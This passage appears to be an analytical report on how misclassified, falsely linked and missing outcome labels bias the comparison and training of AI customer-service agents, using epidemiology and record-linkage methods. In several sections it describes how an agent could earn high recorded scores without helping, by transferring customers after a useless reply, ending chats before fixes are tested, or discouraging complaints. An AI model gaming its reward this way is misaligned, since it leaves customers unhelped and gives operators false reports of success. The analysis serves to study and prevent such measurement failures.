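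The waiting period creates a similar gap even when the customer stays on the same channel. SparrowDesk, which sells help-desk software, waits 24 hours, then treats any later message as a new conversation and lets the earlier resolution stand. Zendesk counts resolutions by conversation, not by customer. Its 72-hour window prevents the same issue from counting twice if the customer returns within it, according to Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters*, but does not cover a customer who returns on the fourth day.

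Whether the customer comes back in time to affect the label depends partly on what the agent told her. She can test advice to restart a router within minutes, but if the agent promises a refund within five working days, she has no reason to complain until the sixth, by which time both waiting periods are over. The agent can also influence which channel she uses, for example by telling her to phone if the problem continues. Two equally bad answers can therefore receive different labels because one sends the customer back later, or through a channel that the company does not match to the original conversation.

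Tracking outcomes for longer and matching them to conversations more accurately can change whether a system appears to work. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied human employees at the online retailer Alibaba, some of whom were randomly given an AI assistant. It suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which the employee could use, edit or ignore. On average, the assistant raised customers' ratings but had no significant effect on how many customers returned with the same issue within three days.

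Ni and colleagues also counted repeat contacts within ten minutes. Among employees who previously had the best ratings, using the assistant increased repeat contacts within both ten minutes and three days, and their ratings fell. The ten-minute count probably picks up conversations that ended before the customer was finished. The three-day count can also include customers who later found that a solution did not work. Neither count would include the customer waiting for her refund.

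The Alibaba study counts a customer's return as a failure only if it is about the same issue. Without that restriction, customers who write often will produce many false links whatever the agent says to them. These false links are closer to random than the missed links, but an agent that mostly serves frequent customers would still look worse than it is.

### Shared accounts

Two people may use one account. If a man asks about a bill on Monday and his wife reports a fault on Tuesday, a system that matches by account will count them as one customer returning after a failed answer. It may also attach her survey response to his chat. Matching by phone number or email address helps only if each has their own.

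Businesses have the same problem on a larger scale. A participant in *CSAT Multiple Participants*, a thread on Intercom's forum, writes that larger customers very often have several people involved in one ticket, and that the survey's limits leave some of the most important customers out of the data. Guessing who gave a rating would fill that gap but could create false links. The agent has no influence over who shares an account, so these errors are close to random within one type of customer. They are probably more common among families and businesses, and will distort a comparison between two versions of an agent if one serves more of these customers.

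### Credit within one conversation

Even when an outcome reaches the right conversation and the right party, the credit still has to be divided among the agent's turns. Usually every turn gets the same credit or blame. *Self-Credit* (2026) explains that multi-turn GRPO gives a whole conversation one advantage and applies it equally to every token, or piece of text, that the model wrote. Zhang's survey of 69 papers on dividing credit, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), gives the example of one wrong tool call at turn 3, where the correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the mistake.

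An agent might greet a customer, check her identity, find her order, misread the returns policy and then write five polite messages based on the mistake. Training makes all of these steps less probable if the conversation fails, and more probable if the customer accepts the wrong answer and leaves. Sher explains that Intercom counts at most one outcome per conversation, even when the customer asks several questions, so a bad answer to the first question may get credit for a good answer to the last.

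Some of these errors cancel out over many conversations. A greeting that opens nearly every conversation gets about as much credit from the successes as blame from the failures. But the agent uses a lengthy identity check mainly in disputes over charges, which fail more often. Unless the baseline accounts for the difficulty of those disputes, the identity check gets part of the blame for their failures.

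Only a few turns may matter much to a failure. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models read failed customer-support conversations and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 4.7% of turns received a high average rating, and the first of these came, on average, 73% of the way through the conversation. Human ratings of 50 conversations and task records from several kinds of work showed the same pattern. Baidya and colleagues treat the ratings as descriptive, and a highly rated turn did not necessarily cause the failure. For example, a late turn in which the customer discovers a mistake may get a high rating even though the agent made the mistake much earlier.

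One response is to score each turn separately. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a simulated customer gives the whole conversation a satisfaction score, and another model judges each of the agent's turns against a set of principles. Learning from both gives the agent more specific feedback, but a turn can follow every principle and still contain the advice that failed.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Coverage, Not Targeting* that concentrating credit on a few turns can also do harm. They used simulated retail customers, and a program scored how much of the company's database was correct at the end of each task. The researchers then trained copies of a model on the same conversations, dividing the credit among the turns differently. They compared the copies after a single update, before the copies could begin to collect different data.

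The untrained model scored 0.522 on new tasks. Spreading the credit over every turn raised this to 0.563, while concentrating it on the turns that had visibly changed the database lowered it to 0.510. Concentrating it on random turns instead gave 0.513. In 98% of the conversations, only one turn had produced any visible progress, usually the final change to an order. Before making that change, the agent had to look up the customer, the order and the product. A successful task needed a chain of five to eight such steps, and spreading the credit rewarded all of them.

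Equal credit is therefore a reasonable default when a company knows only how a conversation ended, provided that the outcome label is correct. Zhou and colleagues used a program to check the database. Without such a check, a failed conversation could be labeled "resolved", and equal credit would then strengthen every step that led to the failure.

Collecting more logs does not necessarily reveal which turn helped. Zhang proves that the text, the action and the result may not show whether an action did good or harm. Suppose customers ask an employee to stop their orders. The employee checks a warehouse system, which the transcript does not include, and sees that half of the parcels have left. He tells those customers to refuse the delivery and cancels the other orders, and every case ends well. The same logs fit two explanations. In the first, refusing delivery would have worked for everyone,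 but cancelling only for the parcels still in the warehouse. In the second, cancelling would have worked for everyone, but refusing only for the parcels already on their way. Refusing delivery is the better general advice under the first explanation and the worse under the second.

Human employees rely on information that an AI agent trained on their conversations may not have. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims from employees' replies against the help documents and customer records that their AI agent could use. These sources fully supported 74.8% of the claims, and about half of the rest concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete. This problem is smaller when an AI agent learns from its own conversations, as long as the log includes everything the agent saw when it chose what to do.

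### Three contacts from one household

This example is invented, but each error in it follows from a practice described above. Maria has returned a coat to an online shop and is waiting for her refund. The shop waits 72 hours before it finalizes a resolution, does not match phone calls to chats, and files each survey under the latest contact from the customer's account.

On Monday Maria asks the AI agent by chat where her money is. It tells her that the refund will arrive within five working days, although nobody has registered the return. She leaves the chat. On Tuesday of the following week she phones. The AI agent finds that the return was never registered and transfers the call, with a summary, to Ben, an employee, who issues the refund. An hour later her husband phones about the same account to change the address on another order. The AI agent changes the wrong order, and he hangs up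 without noticing. That evening Maria gives her call five stars in a text-message survey.

| Contact | Label the AI agent receives | Label it should have received | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's chat | Resolved | Unresolved | Missed link: she returned by phone, after the waiting period |
| Maria's call | Transferred, no rating | Resolved, five stars, with credit shared between the AI agent and Ben | Missed link for the survey, and no credit for the AI agent's part |
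| Her husband's call | Resolved, five stars | Unresolved, no rating | False link: the survey was about Maria's call. The hang-up also counted as a success |

The AI agent helped only in the second contact, but these records mark that contact as a failure and the first and third as successes.

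## What misclassified outcomes do to a comparison of two behaviours

Training on outcome labels compares behaviours, meaning recurring ways of handling a conversation. A behaviour becomes more frequent if its conversations are labelled successful more often than those of the alternatives. Wrong labels don't necessarily spoil this comparison; much depends on whether they are equally common under each behaviour.

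Epidemiologists worked out how misclassified outcomes affect comparisons because they compare disease rates between groups of people, and some of the diagnoses are wrong. In 1954 Bross asked how such errors affect the conclusions of the usual significance tests. He pointed out that hardly anyone misclassifies a patient as alive or dead, whereas a diagnosis can carry a considerable risk of error. For some diseases doctors mainly miss cases, and for others they mainly diagnose the disease in people who don't have it. Like a diagnosis, the label "resolved" on a conversation can easily be wrong.

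### From the true rate to the recorded rate

Two numbers describe the errors in a yes-or-no label. Sensitivity is the share of truly resolved conversations that the software labels resolved. The false-success rate is the share of unresolved conversations that it labels resolved. Medical writers usually give specificity instead, which is one minus the false-success rate. Some linking errors can also be included in these numbers, because both missed and false links can act as misclassification (Doidge and Harron, 2019, *Reflections on modern methods*).

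The recorded successes consist of real successes that the software recognized and failures that it mistook for successes. IARC's *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, adds the two together:

recorded success rate = sensitivity × true success rate + false-success rate × (1 − true success rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives a shorter version:

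recorded success rate = J × true success rate + false-success rate

Here J, known as Youden's index, is sensitivity minus the false-success rate. It is 1 for a perfect label and 0 for a label that is as common on unresolved conversations as on resolved ones. If J is 0.6, a behaviour that resolves ten more conversations per hundred than another gains six more recorded successes per hundred. A behaviour that never resolved anything would have a recorded success rate equal to the false-success rate.

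### Equal error rates

In an invented example, a company assigns customers at random to two behaviours, so both face the same mix of problems. Behaviour A works through the problem with the customer and truly resolves 70% of conversations. Behaviour B gives a quick answer, closes the conversation, and truly resolves 55%. For both, the label has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-success rate of 0.3, so J is 0.6. A's recorded rate is 0.6 × 70% + 30% = 72%, and B's is 0.6 × 55% + 30% = 63%. The recorded gap is 9 points instead of the true 15, but A is still ahead.

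Errors that are equally frequent under every behaviour are called nondifferential misclassification. They add the same false-success rate to both recorded rates, which cancels out when one is subtracted from the other:

recorded difference = J × true difference

Gullen, Bearman and Johnson give this formula in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968) and credit it to earlier work by Rubin and others. They find it somewhat reassuring because, on average, the recorded difference is never larger than the true one, and the better group stays ahead as long as each kind of error affects fewer than half of the cases it could affect.

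The smaller gap is harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, a company would need about 160 conversations per behaviour if it knew the true outcomes, and about 420 with these labels. The extra conversations matter little to a company that has millions.

Engineers who study old conversations instead of running an experiment also have to decide which behaviour each conversation shows, and they can get that wrong. Gullen and colleagues extended the formula to cover this. If the conversations are split evenly between A and B, and 10% of each are filed under the other behaviour regardless of their outcome labels, the gap is multiplied by a further 0.8, which reduces it from 9 points to 7.2.

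Misclassification can distort the ratio between two rates more than the difference between them, particularly when the outcome is rare. Suppose 4% of customers make a formal complaint under one behaviour and 2% under another, and the software detects 90% of the complaints but also flags 5% of the conversations without one. The recorded rates are 8.4% and 6.7%. The difference shrinks only from 2 points to 1.7, but the first behaviour now appears to cause 1.25 times as many complaints instead of twice as many. Copeland and others charted this effect in 1977. According to CTSpedia's *Example of Misclassification Bias*, a teaching page for clinical researchers, their figure shows that when about 5% of the exposed group have the outcome, a five-point fall in specificity can leave a recorded risk ratio of only 1.2.

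Errors in administrative records have made real differences look smaller in this way. *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design* describes studies that used billing data to identify hospital admissions for COVID-19. The data included patients who came in for other reasons and tested positive without symptoms. This error occurred at similar rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, so the vaccines looked less effective than they were.

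### Unequal error rates

Now suppose that B's customers tend to give up silently, and that the software counts silence as success. B's false-success rate rises to 0.7 while everything else stays the same. For every 1,000 conversations, the results are:

| | A | B, same error rates as A | B, customers give up silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly resolved | 700 | 550 | 550 |
| Truly resolved and labelled resolved | 630 | 495 | 495 |
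| Unresolved but labelled resolved | 90 | 135 | 315 |
| All labelled resolved | 720 | 630 | 810 |

B's recorded rate is now 81%, nine points above A's, although its true resolution rate is still 15 points below A's. Errors whose frequency depends on the behaviour are called differential misclassification.

Two behaviours can have different false-success rates even when the software labels both by the same rule, because they can fail in different ways. Suppose the software labels as resolved 90% of unresolved customers who leave silently and 10% of those who complain, whichever behaviour the agent used. If a quarter of A's failures end in silence and the rest in complaints, A's false-success rate is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. If three quarters of B's failures end in silence, B's rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

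A false-success rate of 0.7 is high but not absurd for a loose label. Ada's figures for its earlier product were 70% of conversations contained and 30% resolved. At least 40 of every 70 unresolved conversations must therefore have counted as contained, which is a false-success rate of at least 0.57.

B overtakes A well before 0.7. The two recorded rates are equal when

0.9 × 0.55 + (B's false-success rate) × 0.45 = 0.72

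which gives a false-success rate of 0.5. Below this tipping point the labels favour A, and above it they favour B.

The general formula allows both kinds of error to differ. Write p, s and f for A's true success rate, sensitivity and false-success rate, and p′, s′ and f′ for B's. Then

recorded difference = (s − f)(p − p′) + (s − s′)p′ + (f − f′)(1 − p′)

The first term is the true difference, scaled down by A's J. The second is the bias from unequal sensitivities, and the third is the bias from unequal false-success rates. In the example, the sum is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0 × 0.55 − 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.09 + 0 − 0.18 = −0.09, which is B's nine-point lead.

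*The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference Between Two Proportions* attributes most of the bias to false-positive rates, and in particular to the difference between the two groups' rates. This is usually the case in medicine. When a disease is uncommon and affects, say, 5% of people, the formula multiplies a difference in false-positive rates by 0.95 and a difference in sensitivities by only 0.05. Customer-service agents resolve a large share of their conversations, so the two weights are closer together. In the example, the weight is 0.45 for false-success rates and 0.55 for sensitivities, so a gap in sensitivity would cause slightly more bias than an equal gap in false-success rates.

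Sensitivity could well differ between the behaviours too. A customer whom A has helped may stay to ask something else, and under Intercom's rule a follow-up question normally prevents the conversation from being counted as resolved. With the false-success rate back at 0.3 for both behaviours and B's sensitivity still at 0.9, A's measured success rate would fall below B's if A's sensitivity were below about 0.77.

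The most careful behaviour may uncover the most failures. IARC gives the example of prostate cancer among firefighters, who are probably screened more than the general population. Screening finds cancers that would otherwise go unrecorded, so firefighters could have a higher recorded rate without having more cancer. Similarly, an agent that asks customers to test a fix before they leave will hear about the fixes that didn't work. If an agent ends the conversation before the customer tests the fix, some of its failures will be recorded as successes.

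The smaller the true difference between two behaviours, the smaller the difference in labelling errors needed to reverse their recorded order. Suppose A truly resolved 57% of conversations and B 55%. With a sensitivity of 0.9 for both and a false-success rate of 0.3 for A, their recorded rates would be equal if B's false-success rate were about 0.327, and B would appear better at any higher rate. Engineers often choose between versions this close. Apex 1.0's recorded lead over the models it replaced was two points.

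Companies rarely know these error rates, but they can calculate how unequal the rates would have to be to produce a recorded lead on their own. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) proves that if two behaviours truly resolve the same share of conversations, at least one of two ratios, that of their sensitivities or that of their false-success rates, must be as large as the ratio of their recorded resolution rates. This is because the recorded ratio is a weighted average of the other two.

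In the example, B's recorded rate is 81/72 = 1.125 times A's. For unequal errors to explain the whole difference, B's false-success rate would have to be at least 1.125 times A's, or about 0.34, because a difference in sensitivity alone would require B's sensitivity to exceed 1. The false-success rate needed may be much higher than 0.34. If both sensitivities were 0.9 and both behaviours resolved 70% of conversations, it would have to be 0.6. For Apex 1.0, the recorded ratio is 73.1/71.1, or about 1.03. Unequal errors could not explain the whole lead if Apex's sensitivity and false-success rate were both less than 1.03 times those of the other models, but showing that would require precise measurements of both.

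Collecting more labels doesn't help. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists the belief that it does as the first of five myths about measurement error. A larger sample brings the estimate closer to its expected value, but the errors have moved that value away from the truth. With 100 conversations for each behaviour, A would still come out ahead of B by luck in about one comparison in 15. With 1,000 each, B would come out ahead almost every time.

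### Better than chance within each behaviour

The label in this example is informative about both behaviours. Under A, the software labels 90% of resolved conversations and 30% of unresolved ones as resolved. Under B, it does so for 90% and 70%. J is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, so in both cases a conversation labelled resolved is more likely than average to have actually been resolved. An engineer who checked the label separately for each behaviour would find it better than chance both times.

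Each behaviour's recorded success rate starts at its false-success rate, 30% for A and 70% for B, and rises as the behaviour resolves more conversations. B would have a recorded rate of 70% even if it resolved none, and A would have to resolve two thirds of its conversations to match that.

Keeping every error rate below one half would not be enough. Gullen and colleagues found that condition reassuring, but they assumed equal error rates in both groups. If sensitivity is 0.9 for both behaviours and the false-success rate is 0.1 for A and 0.45 for B, A's recorded success rate is 66% and B's is about 70%, so B still appears better.

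A company's resolution label can therefore agree with careful human judgement in most cases, and the company can still rank two versions of its agent wrongly. In the main example, the label is correct for 84% of A's conversations and 63% of B's. An overall accuracy figure would hide this difference, which matters for the ranking.

### When equal errors do more than shrink the gap

When two groups are compared on a yes-or-no outcome, nondifferential errors on average bias the result "towards the null", that is, towards finding no effect, if the errors are exactly equal across the groups and independent of each other and nothing else distorts the comparison. *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* (Jurek, Greenland and colleagues, 2005) warns that even small departures from equality can produce substantial bias in the other direction. Many researchers nevertheless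 assume that nondifferential errors always bias a result towards the null, so that a recorded difference, if anything, understates the truth. The 2005 paper traces misuse of the rule back to at least 1958, and *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (2025) still calls the belief a common misconception.

Later work found that Gullen and colleagues' reassuring results can fail when there are more than two categories. According to IARC, when researchers sort people into several levels of exposure, nondifferential errors can make the risk look too high at an intermediate level and too low at the highest, and can even reverse the trend across levels. Gullen and colleagues had not worked out this case, but thought it likely, "on intuitive grounds", that their results would carry over.

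The same can happen when behaviours are misclassified. Suppose an agent handles three groups of 1,000 conversations, asking no diagnostic questions in the first, one in the second and several in the third. It resolves 50% of each of the first two groups and 80% of the third. The outcome labels are perfect, but the program that sorts conversations by the number of questions puts 30% of the third group into the second, regardless of outcome. The second group now holds 1,300 conversations and 740 successes, a rate of 57%. Asking one question therefore appears to raise the resolution rate by seven points, although it has no effect.

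Merging categories can also make equal error rates unequal. The software that counted silence as success had the same error rate under A as under B for customers who left silently. This was also true for customers who complained. The rates differed between A and B only when both groups were combined into one category, "unresolved".

Errors in recording the behaviour and the outcome can also depend on each other. Suppose behaviours A and B are each used in 1,000 conversations and both truly resolve 60%, and a language model reads the transcripts to record both the behaviour and the outcome. In one conversation in ten, whatever its behaviour and outcome, a warm closing message causes the model to record "behaviour A, resolved". The model records the rest correctly, so it files 1,100 conversations under A, 740 of them as resolved, and 900 under B, 540 of them as resolved. The recorded rates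 are 67% and 60%. Each error on its own is nondifferential, but because they occur in the same conversations, they create a seven-point difference where none exists. Van Smeden and colleagues note that when researchers measure both the group and the outcome with error, the bias can go in either direction unless both variables have only two categories and the errors are strictly independent and nondifferential.

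If the errors in a numerical score are random and average out to zero, they make a comparison of averages noisier but don't shrink the difference between the two behaviours. Errors in a yes-or-no label can't average out this way, because a real success can only be marked down and a real failure can only be marked up. Five-star ratings have the same limitation at one and five stars, so they would avoid the shrinkage only partly.

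Finally, the rule describes an average over many repetitions of a study, but a company usually has only one set of results. Jurek and colleagues simulated 10,000 studies, each with 10,000 people, half of them exposed to something that raised their risk from 1% to 1.5%. They then misclassified the exposure of 20% of people at random. The average recorded risk ratio was 1.28, below the true 1.5, as the rule predicts. But 19% of the studies gave a ratio above 1.5, and 9% gave one below 1, which would make the exposure look protective. When they raised the risks to 10% and 15%, so that each study contained many more cases, almost every result fell between 1 and 1.5.

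Errors in outcomes don't reduce the variation due to chance. If A and B both have a false-success rate of 0.3, the recorded gap averages 9 points, while the true gap is 15. With only 100 conversations each, the recorded gap would exceed 15 points about 18% of the time, and B would come out ahead about 9% of the time. If only significant results were reported, A's reported leads would average about 17 points, more than the true difference, because a lead would have to reach about 13 points to be significant in a test that small. With 10,000 conversations each, the recorded gap would nearly always be within about a point and a half of 9.

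## What wrongly linked and missing outcomes do

An accurate label still misleads if it is linked to the wrong conversation or to none. Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan studied the effect of false links in 1965. They assumed that every record had the same chance of a correct match, and that a wrong match was equally likely to be with any other record. Under these simple assumptions, false links shrink every difference by the same proportion.

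### Labels from random conversations

Let λ be the share of conversations, the same under both behaviours, whose label comes from a random other conversation. A behaviour's recorded success rate is then

(1 − λ) × its rate with correct links + λ × the average rate over all conversations

The last term is the same for both behaviours, so it disappears when one rate is subtracted from the other:

recorded difference = (1 − λ) × difference with correct links

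In the running example, behaviour A truly resolves 70% of conversations and behaviour B 55%. If they handle equal numbers of conversations, the average is 62.5%. With accurate labels and λ = 0.2, A's recorded rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 62.5% = 68.5% and B's is 56.5%, so the gap falls from 15 points to 12.

Random false links therefore act like nondifferential misclassification with a J of 1 − λ. If the labels are also inaccurate, with the J of 0.6 used earlier, the two factors multiply and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 15 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 7.2 points. The data needed for the same relative precision grows with the square of the shrinkage, which is (15/7.2)², or about 4.3. The exact multiple is slightly lower because the recorded rates vary a little less by chance than the true ones. A company would need about 660 conversations per behaviour for an 80% chance of a significant result, compared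 with 160 if it knew the true outcomes.

The company may not notice the problem, because swapping labels between conversations doesn't change its overall success rate. Scheuren and Winkler (1993), in *Regression Analysis of Data Files that Are Computer Matched*, recount the 1965 proof that such swaps change neither the average nor the variance. Doidge and Harron point out that a false link also does no harm when the wrong record happens to contain the right information. In the example, a label from a random conversation matches the true outcome slightly more than half the time, so 20% false links produce only about 9% wrong labels. Checking the labels only against the true outcomes would therefore miss over half of the false links.

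### Labels from the same queue or from a colleague

Scheuren and Winkler doubt that wrong matches are ever equally likely in practice. Software usually confuses records that resemble each other. *Estimation in exponential family Regression based on linked data* (Wang, Ben-David and Slawski, 2020) gives the example of two files that share only age, sex and postcode. Both files contain two 45-year-old women from the same postcode, and the shared details don't show which of them was unemployed for 7 weeks and which for 11.

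In a contact centre, a late wrap-up code usually goes to the next contact in the same queue. The wrong labels can then have a different average under A than under B, and that difference doesn't cancel:

recorded difference = (1 − λ) × difference with correct links + λ × (average of A's wrong labels − average of B's wrong labels)

This is unlikely to erase a 15-point lead. With λ = 0.2, B would draw level with A only if the success rate among B's wrong labels were 60 points higher than among A's. If A's true lead were only two points, a difference of 8 points would be enough.

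Suppose a company has two queues of 1,000 conversations each. In the password queue, A resolves 95% and B resolves 85%. In the queue for disputed charges, A resolves 50% and B resolves 40%. The agent uses A for 200 of the password problems and 800 of the disputes, and B for the rest. Even with perfect labels, B looks better overall, at 76% to A's 59%, because the agent uses it mostly for password problems, which are easier to resolve. Comparing the two within each queue shows that A is 10 points better in both.

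If 20% of the labels now come from a random other conversation in the same queue, A's lead within each queue shrinks from 10 points to 8, but B's misleading overall lead grows from 17 points to about 18. The success rates of the two queues stay at 87% and 48%. False links within a queue thus remove information about the agent's replies but not about the customers' problems. If every label came from another conversation in the queue, one could still tell from them that password problems are easy, but not whether A is better than B. Without a separate baseline for each queue, training would reward whatever the agent tends to do with customers with easy problems.

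The standard model of linkage error has a similar structure. Chambers (2009), in *Regression analysis of probability-linked data*, divides the records into blocks and assumes that false links occur only within a block. In a block of M records, each record is linked to its correct partner with probability 1 − λ and to each of the M − 1 wrong ones with probability λ/(M − 1). Statisticians call this exchangeable linkage error. The error rate λ can differ between blocks, so A's lead may shrink by a tenth in one queue and by half in another.

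The model doesn't fit labels that come from an employee who took over the conversation, because the agent influences when that happens. Suppose the agent resolves 60% of a certain kind of problem alone, employees resolve 80% of the problems it transfers, and the company credits the agent with the final outcome either way. The agent's recorded success rate is then 60% plus 20 points times the share it transfers. An agent that sent every customer to an employee after one useless message would score 80%. The wrong labels credit the agent with the employees' work, so they reward it for transferring more customers instead of diluting the comparison.

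### False links that depend on the behaviour or the outcome

Methods for analysing linked data generally assume that linkage is non-informative. *Domain estimation under informative linkage* (Chambers, Salvati and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual version of this assumption, in which successes and failures are equally likely to have a false link among conversations with the same behaviour. False links can still be more common under one behaviour than another. A stronger version also requires false links to be unrelated to the behaviour.

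Slawski, West and colleagues (2024) rely on the stronger version in *A general framework for regression with mismatched data based on mixture modelling*, where they treat linked data as a mixture. A link is correct with probability h, in which case the outcome follows the real relationship between behaviour and outcome. Otherwise the link is false, and the outcome is a random draw from all the outcomes in the data. The analyst can't see which links are false, but h may vary with clues such as how well the two records matched. For a yes-or-no label and a constant h, this model reduces to the earlier formula with h = 1 − λ.

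Treating wrong labels as a random draw from all conversations gives wrong estimates when one behaviour attracts more false links. Suppose behaviours A and B are equally common and have true success rates of 70% and 55%, and that 10% of A's labels and 40% of B's are shuffled at random among the conversations they came from. Most of the shuffled labels come from B's conversations, so their success rate is 58%, below the overall average of 62.5%. A's recorded rate is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 58% = 68.8%, and B's is 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 58% = 56.2%. An analyst who knew both error rates but assumed that the wrong labels averaged 62.5% would estimate true rates of 69.5% and 52%, a gap of 17.5 points instead of 15.

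*Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (Bukke and Slawski, 2025) extends the mixture model to cover this case. It replaces the average over all outcomes with one that gives more weight to records more likely to have a false link. In one simulation, 1,000 records fell into two groups whose outcomes truly differed by 2 units. About 22% of the links were false, and false links were much more common in one group than the other.

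An analysis that ignored the false links underestimated the difference by 0.30 on average. The older mixture model still underestimated it by 0.11, even when Bukke and Slawski gave it the right clues about which links were false. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only about 25% of runs, when they should do so in 95%. The new model's average error was 0.002, and its intervals contained the true value in 96% of runs.

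The assumption doesn't always matter this much. In another simulation, 28% of the links were correct in one block and 97% in the other, and each record's block depended on the variable under study. The older model, given each record's block, estimated the slope to within about half a percent.

Bukke and Slawski also took 1,000 correctly linked people from an Italian income survey and scrambled some of the links. The slope measures how much higher a person's 2010 income was for each extra euro of income in 2008.

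| False links | Slope that random false links would give, (1 − λ) × 0.81 | Slope found when ignoring the false links |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 15% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.12 |

The analysis used robust regression, which gives less weight to points far from the line. This probably limited the damage when there were few false links. When 50% of the links were false, the false links mostly affected people with unusual incomes, who have the most influence on the slope. The proportion of false links is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows which people they affect.

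The hardest case is when false links depend on the outcome itself, even among conversations with the same behaviour. This is likely in customer service, because a customer whose problem persists may phone, creating another record that the software can confuse with the first, while a customer whose problem is solved has no reason to make contact again. Bukke and Slawski show that the correctly linked records are then no longer typical of the rest. Removing the false links would therefore leave a biased sample. They add that the relationship among the wrongly linked records seems impossible to recover without further assumptions, even if an analyst knows exactly which links are false.

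Chambers and colleagues simulated the average outcomes of ten groups under this kind of linkage. When records with high outcomes were more likely to enter the analysis, ordinary averages of the linked data were biased, and so was one of the two methods that corrected for false links. The other method stayed accurate in all twelve scenarios, apparently helped by having the true average outcome of each block. They say they did not expect this and have not fully explained it.

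They also linked two registers of 1,280 Brazilian agricultural producers after swapping some first and second names. One common linking method made 473 false links on average. In samples from the linked data, average production was 5.2% too high for fisheries and between 0.7% and 1.7% too low for crops, livestock and forestry. If those industries were an agent's behaviours, one would have looked better than it was and the others worse, even though the software applied the same matching rules to all of them.

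### Customers who don't answer

Missing labels can bias a comparison even if all the remaining labels are accurate and correctly linked. Suppose a company trains only on survey replies, customers are satisfied exactly when the agent solves their problem, and everyone who replies is honest. Satisfied customers reply 10% of the time and dissatisfied ones 20%. Agents A and B each handle 2,000 conversations.

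| | A | B | B, if its manner discourages complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | 1,400 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Satisfied customers who reply | 140 | 110 | 110 |
| Dissatisfied customers | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| Dissatisfied customers who reply | 120 | 180 | 45 |
| Satisfied share of replies | 54% | 38% | 71% |

With the same reply rates for both behaviours, the survey makes each look much worse than it is, but A stays ahead. The order survives because

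satisfied replies ÷ dissatisfied replies = (satisfied customers ÷ dissatisfied customers) × (reply rate of the satisfied ÷ reply rate of the dissatisfied)

and the last factor is one half for A and B alike. The gap doesn't shrink either. It is 16 points in the survey and 15 in reality.

In the last column, B's manner is so breezy or so final that dissatisfied customers see no point in complaining, and only 5% of them reply. B solves no more problems than before, but its score rises from 38% to 71% and overtakes A's. B would match A's score if about 10.5% of its dissatisfied customers replied. B's score rises because its manner discourages dissatisfied customers from replying more than it discourages satisfied ones. If it halved the reply rates of both groups, the score would stay at 38%.

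The company could notice that B's replies had dropped from 290 to 155 and suspect a problem, but it couldn't tell from the count alone which customers had stopped answering.

### Outcomes that never reach their conversation

Slawski and colleagues compare missed links to survey nonresponse. The arithmetic above applies to them, with the chance of a successful link in place of the chance of a reply, but only if the company leaves conversations without a linked outcome out of its training data. Doidge and Harron distinguish this from treating a missing link as information, as when a researcher finds no death record for a patient and concludes that the patient is alive.

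Companies drop some conversations that have no linked outcome and count others as successes. A conversation with no linked survey usually has no score, so a missed link removes it from the sample. A conversation with no linked repeat contact counts as resolved, so a missed link makes a failure look like a success. A false link to a repeat contact makes a success look like a failure. These two errors can offset each other in the overall resolution rate while affecting different behaviours.

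Some conversations have no outcome of their own. Zhang and Tuoto (2020), in *Linkage-data linear regression*, point out that the exchangeable model does not hold for such records, because any link to them must be false. If a customer never answered a survey, any survey score attached to her conversation belongs to someone else or to another of her contacts. A behaviour that discourages replies would therefore leave fewer conversations with their own score and more open to false links.

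Missed links can also change how many cases a company counts. In Doidge and Harron's example, two hospital admissions count as one person admitted twice if the records are linked, but as two people admitted once each if they are not. Likewise, a customer who needs two conversations to solve one problem can appear as two customers with one solved problem each. Training would then count two successes for her, but only one for a customer whose problem the agent solved in one conversation.

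### Evidence from health records

Health researchers can measure these effects when they know the true links for some patients. In *Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses using data*, Rentsch, Harron and colleagues (2018) studied 405 people in rural Tanzania who had just learned they had HIV. Fieldworkers had confirmed many of the links with the patients. In the correctly linked data, people diagnosed at a clinic registered for care at 4.98 times the rate of those diagnosed during a village survey.

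The researchers then let software link the records without human help. When it accepted the best match for every person, 39% of the links were false and the ratio fell to 2.76. On the statistical model's logarithmic scale, this is 63% of the true effect, close to the 61% that the (1 − λ) rule predicts. The agreement may be partly luck, because the rule applies to simple differences and these false links were not random.

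Stricter matching reduced the false links but did not restore the true result. At the strictest setting, only 10% of the links were false, but the sample shrank to 106 people. The estimated ratio was 1.70, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 16.87, too wide to support any conclusion. The remaining people were also unrepresentative, because the software more often missed those diagnosed at a clinic.

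*A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* (Harron, Doidge and colleagues, 2017) used enough records to separate this bias from chance. It linked the hospital records of mothers and babies in England for 72,817 births with known correct matches. In the correctly linked data, Black and White mothers had almost the same odds of complications at delivery, with an odds ratio of 0.98. A strict rule that required exact agreement on details such as the hospital and the mother's age made only 0.1% false links but missed 51.5% of the true ones. In the records linked by this rule, the ratio was 0.80 and the confidence interval excluded 1, so Black mothers wrongly appeared to be at lower risk.

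Harron and colleagues attribute this to selection, because the software had more trouble linking both Black mothers and mothers with complications. A looser method made more false links (0.9%) but missed only 0.4% of the true ones, and gave a ratio of 0.97. False links usually weaken a real association, as in Tanzania, while missed links change who is in the sample and can create an association where none exists.

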